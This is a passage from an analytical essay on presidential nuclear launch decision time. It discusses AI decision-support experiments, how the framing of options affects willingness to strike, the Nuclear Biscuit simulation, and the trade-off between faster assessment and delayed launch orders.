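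Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that Ohlund himself warned against reading too much into the comparison. Most participants were trained for air operations, and the organizers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. They also had to work with unclassified approximations of their usual systems and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the developers of the best program reformatted all of it so their software could use it. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the team's model of planning, and none of the programs was ready for operational use.

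Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, said the software gave her team "a solid starting point to build from". Her team apparently used at least some of the saved time to improve a draft. The Air Force has published how fast the programs were and how many plans they produced, but it doesn't seem to have measured how long people then spent choosing among the plans. That would be the most useful measurement for the argument about decision time.

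A president on a missile warning call would be in a very different situation. The Air Force tested staff who were planning conventional operations, and the software saved them time drawing up plans. Like the planning tool Cotton described, such software would help mainly in a regional war, because the options for responding to a missile attack already exist.

### A longer list of options

More options would not necessarily lead to a better decision. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a survey experiment with 2,957 American participants, examined how the available alternatives affect people's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Participants read a mock news article about a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win, with the number of soldiers who would die varying between versions. They chose between continuing the ground war and ending it with a nuclear strike. The strike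 would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in half of the versions and two million in the other half.

Later in the survey, everyone could choose among the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. The researchers had predicted that the smaller strike would gain support once people could compare the two. They report that people appalled by a strike may come to support it as a "lesser evil" when the alternative would kill millions. Nobody had to choose between the two strikes, because the ground war was still an option.

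The participants were members of the public deciding, without a deadline, whether to use nuclear weapons first. A president under attack has other reasons to act, so the result may not carry over. But if the same effect occurs in a crisis, software that produces dozens of nuclear options could make some look moderate only because others are worse. The researchers want decision-support systems designed to reduce this danger. A simple precaution would be to put waiting at the top of every list of options and describe its consequences as fully as those of the strikes.

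### Whether fast assessments create pressure for fast answers

Critics of AI in nuclear command worry that speeding up one part of the process will speed up the rest. If the assessment, the options and a recommendation all arrive within seconds, a president who then says nothing for five minutes may seem to be holding everyone up. Advisers might press for an answer sooner than the deadline requires, and the president would then spend less time deliberating despite having more time available.

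Strategic Command's language gives the critics some support. Shanahan quotes General Cotton's March 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, but software designed to accelerate decisions may not give leaders more time to make them. Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He also warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation.

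Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can always wait. They add that conference scripts have become more conversational and that training scenarios focus less on a massive attack than they used to, which should reduce the pressure to decide quickly.

This reply is correct about the president's authority, but the critics are worried about what a president would feel able to do. Chambers and colleagues themselves say the conference system is built so that a president can decide quickly when only minutes are left. They also think that in some circumstances waiting would leave the United States in "a graver situation". An adviser who believed this would have a duty to tell the president, even if the script was politely worded.

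An exercise could test which side is right about how people behave on such calls. Officials could give some stand-in presidents the assessment at minute two and others at minute four, with the same deadline for both groups, and compare how long they took to decide. No such test seems to be public. A procedural rule might also help by reserving the saved time for deliberation, which faster software alone does not do. The briefing officer could begin by telling the president how many minutes remain, and then wait until the last two to ask for a choice.

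### The Nuclear Biscuit

*The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation, is the closest thing to an experiment on how a president would use the minutes available. It is named after the card that carries the president's identification codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), designed it while visiting Princeton University. Participants are sworn in as president, then learn that nuclear missiles are on their way. They have to decide what to do before the missiles destroy the American silos.

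IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* says participants have 15 minutes and can choose among strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Other descriptions of the project say participants have seven minutes to decide. The longer figure may include the warning and briefing, in which case the seven minutes would match the time for deliberation in Blair's schedule.

According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers collected their data between September and December 2021. They recruited students at Princeton and people who worked on policy in Washington. The programme's page does not give the number of participants. An abstract for a seminar at the programme describes the work as one experiment and two "controlled observations".

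Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the page for a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of the participants chose to launch nuclear weapons. They often escalated the conflict even when warned that the information was uncertain or might be a false alarm. Weiner says in the interview that people under this pressure fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and try to protect military assets before human lives.

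According to the seminar abstract, the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike. In a lecture covered by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2025), Weiner went further, arguing that emotion and intuition play the main role and that leaders may form their preferences on the spot. She based this on the simulation and a separate survey experiment.

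The two-thirds figure should be treated as preliminary because outsiders can't yet check these conclusions against a full published analysis. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of participants' words and actions in an academic archive, with release delayed until December 2025. The archive's entry lists no related publications.

The simulation also differs from the real case in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants knew that nobody would die, and some may have launched because they had come for a simulation about launching. A real president would know some of the advisers and might have good reasons to trust or distrust them. But most presidents have had little practice at this decision, so an unprepared participant may be a reasonable substitute. Global Zero, a group that campaigns for nuclear disarmament, helped to design and pay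 for the project, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat it.

The larger problem for the argument about faster assessment is that the public summaries don't compare people who had different amounts of time. With two more minutes, some participants might have gotten past the first shock and asked whether the warning could be false. But if Weiner is right that people make up a preference on the spot, they might equally have used the time to find reasons for it. Someone who launched to save the silo missiles would still have had that motive after nine minutes instead of seven.

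### Minutes before the order, hours after it

A delayed order, which Winnefeld calls "decide under attack", would give the president a different kind of time. The table uses Blair's figures for an attack by land-based missiles to compare a delayed order with the limiting case of faster assessment, in which assessment takes five seconds.

| Change | Time to deliberate before giving an order | Time to cancel it afterwards |
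|---|---|---|
| None | 7 minutes | None once the missiles launch |
| Faster assessment | 9 min 55 s | None once the missiles launch |
| Delayed order | 14 minutes | A few hours |
| Both | 16 min 55 s | A few hours |

If "a few hours" means three, the time to cancel is about sixty times what faster assessment could add, which is about three minutes at most. By the end of those hours, the president would also know whether warheads had landed, and advisers who missed the first call could have joined a later one. Faster assessment, by contrast, would give the president more time with roughly the same evidence.

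Leaders would not necessarily spend the hours deliberating either. After a real attack, the president might be travelling, injured or cut off, and many advisers would probably want the order to stand. A delayed order would also make launching the default, so a president who couldn't decide whether to cancel it would end up launching, whereas a president who can't decide today launches nothing. The survey on nuclear options suggests a further risk that a president who would otherwise have waited might choose a delayed strike because it looks so restrained compared with an immediate one.

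The advantage of the delayed order is greatest in a false alarm. Suppose real presidents behaved like the participants in the simulation, and two-thirds would order a launch on an uncertain warning. Three more minutes would help only those who changed their minds within that time. With a delayed order, the others could still cancel the launch when no warheads arrived, as long as they could reach the forces.
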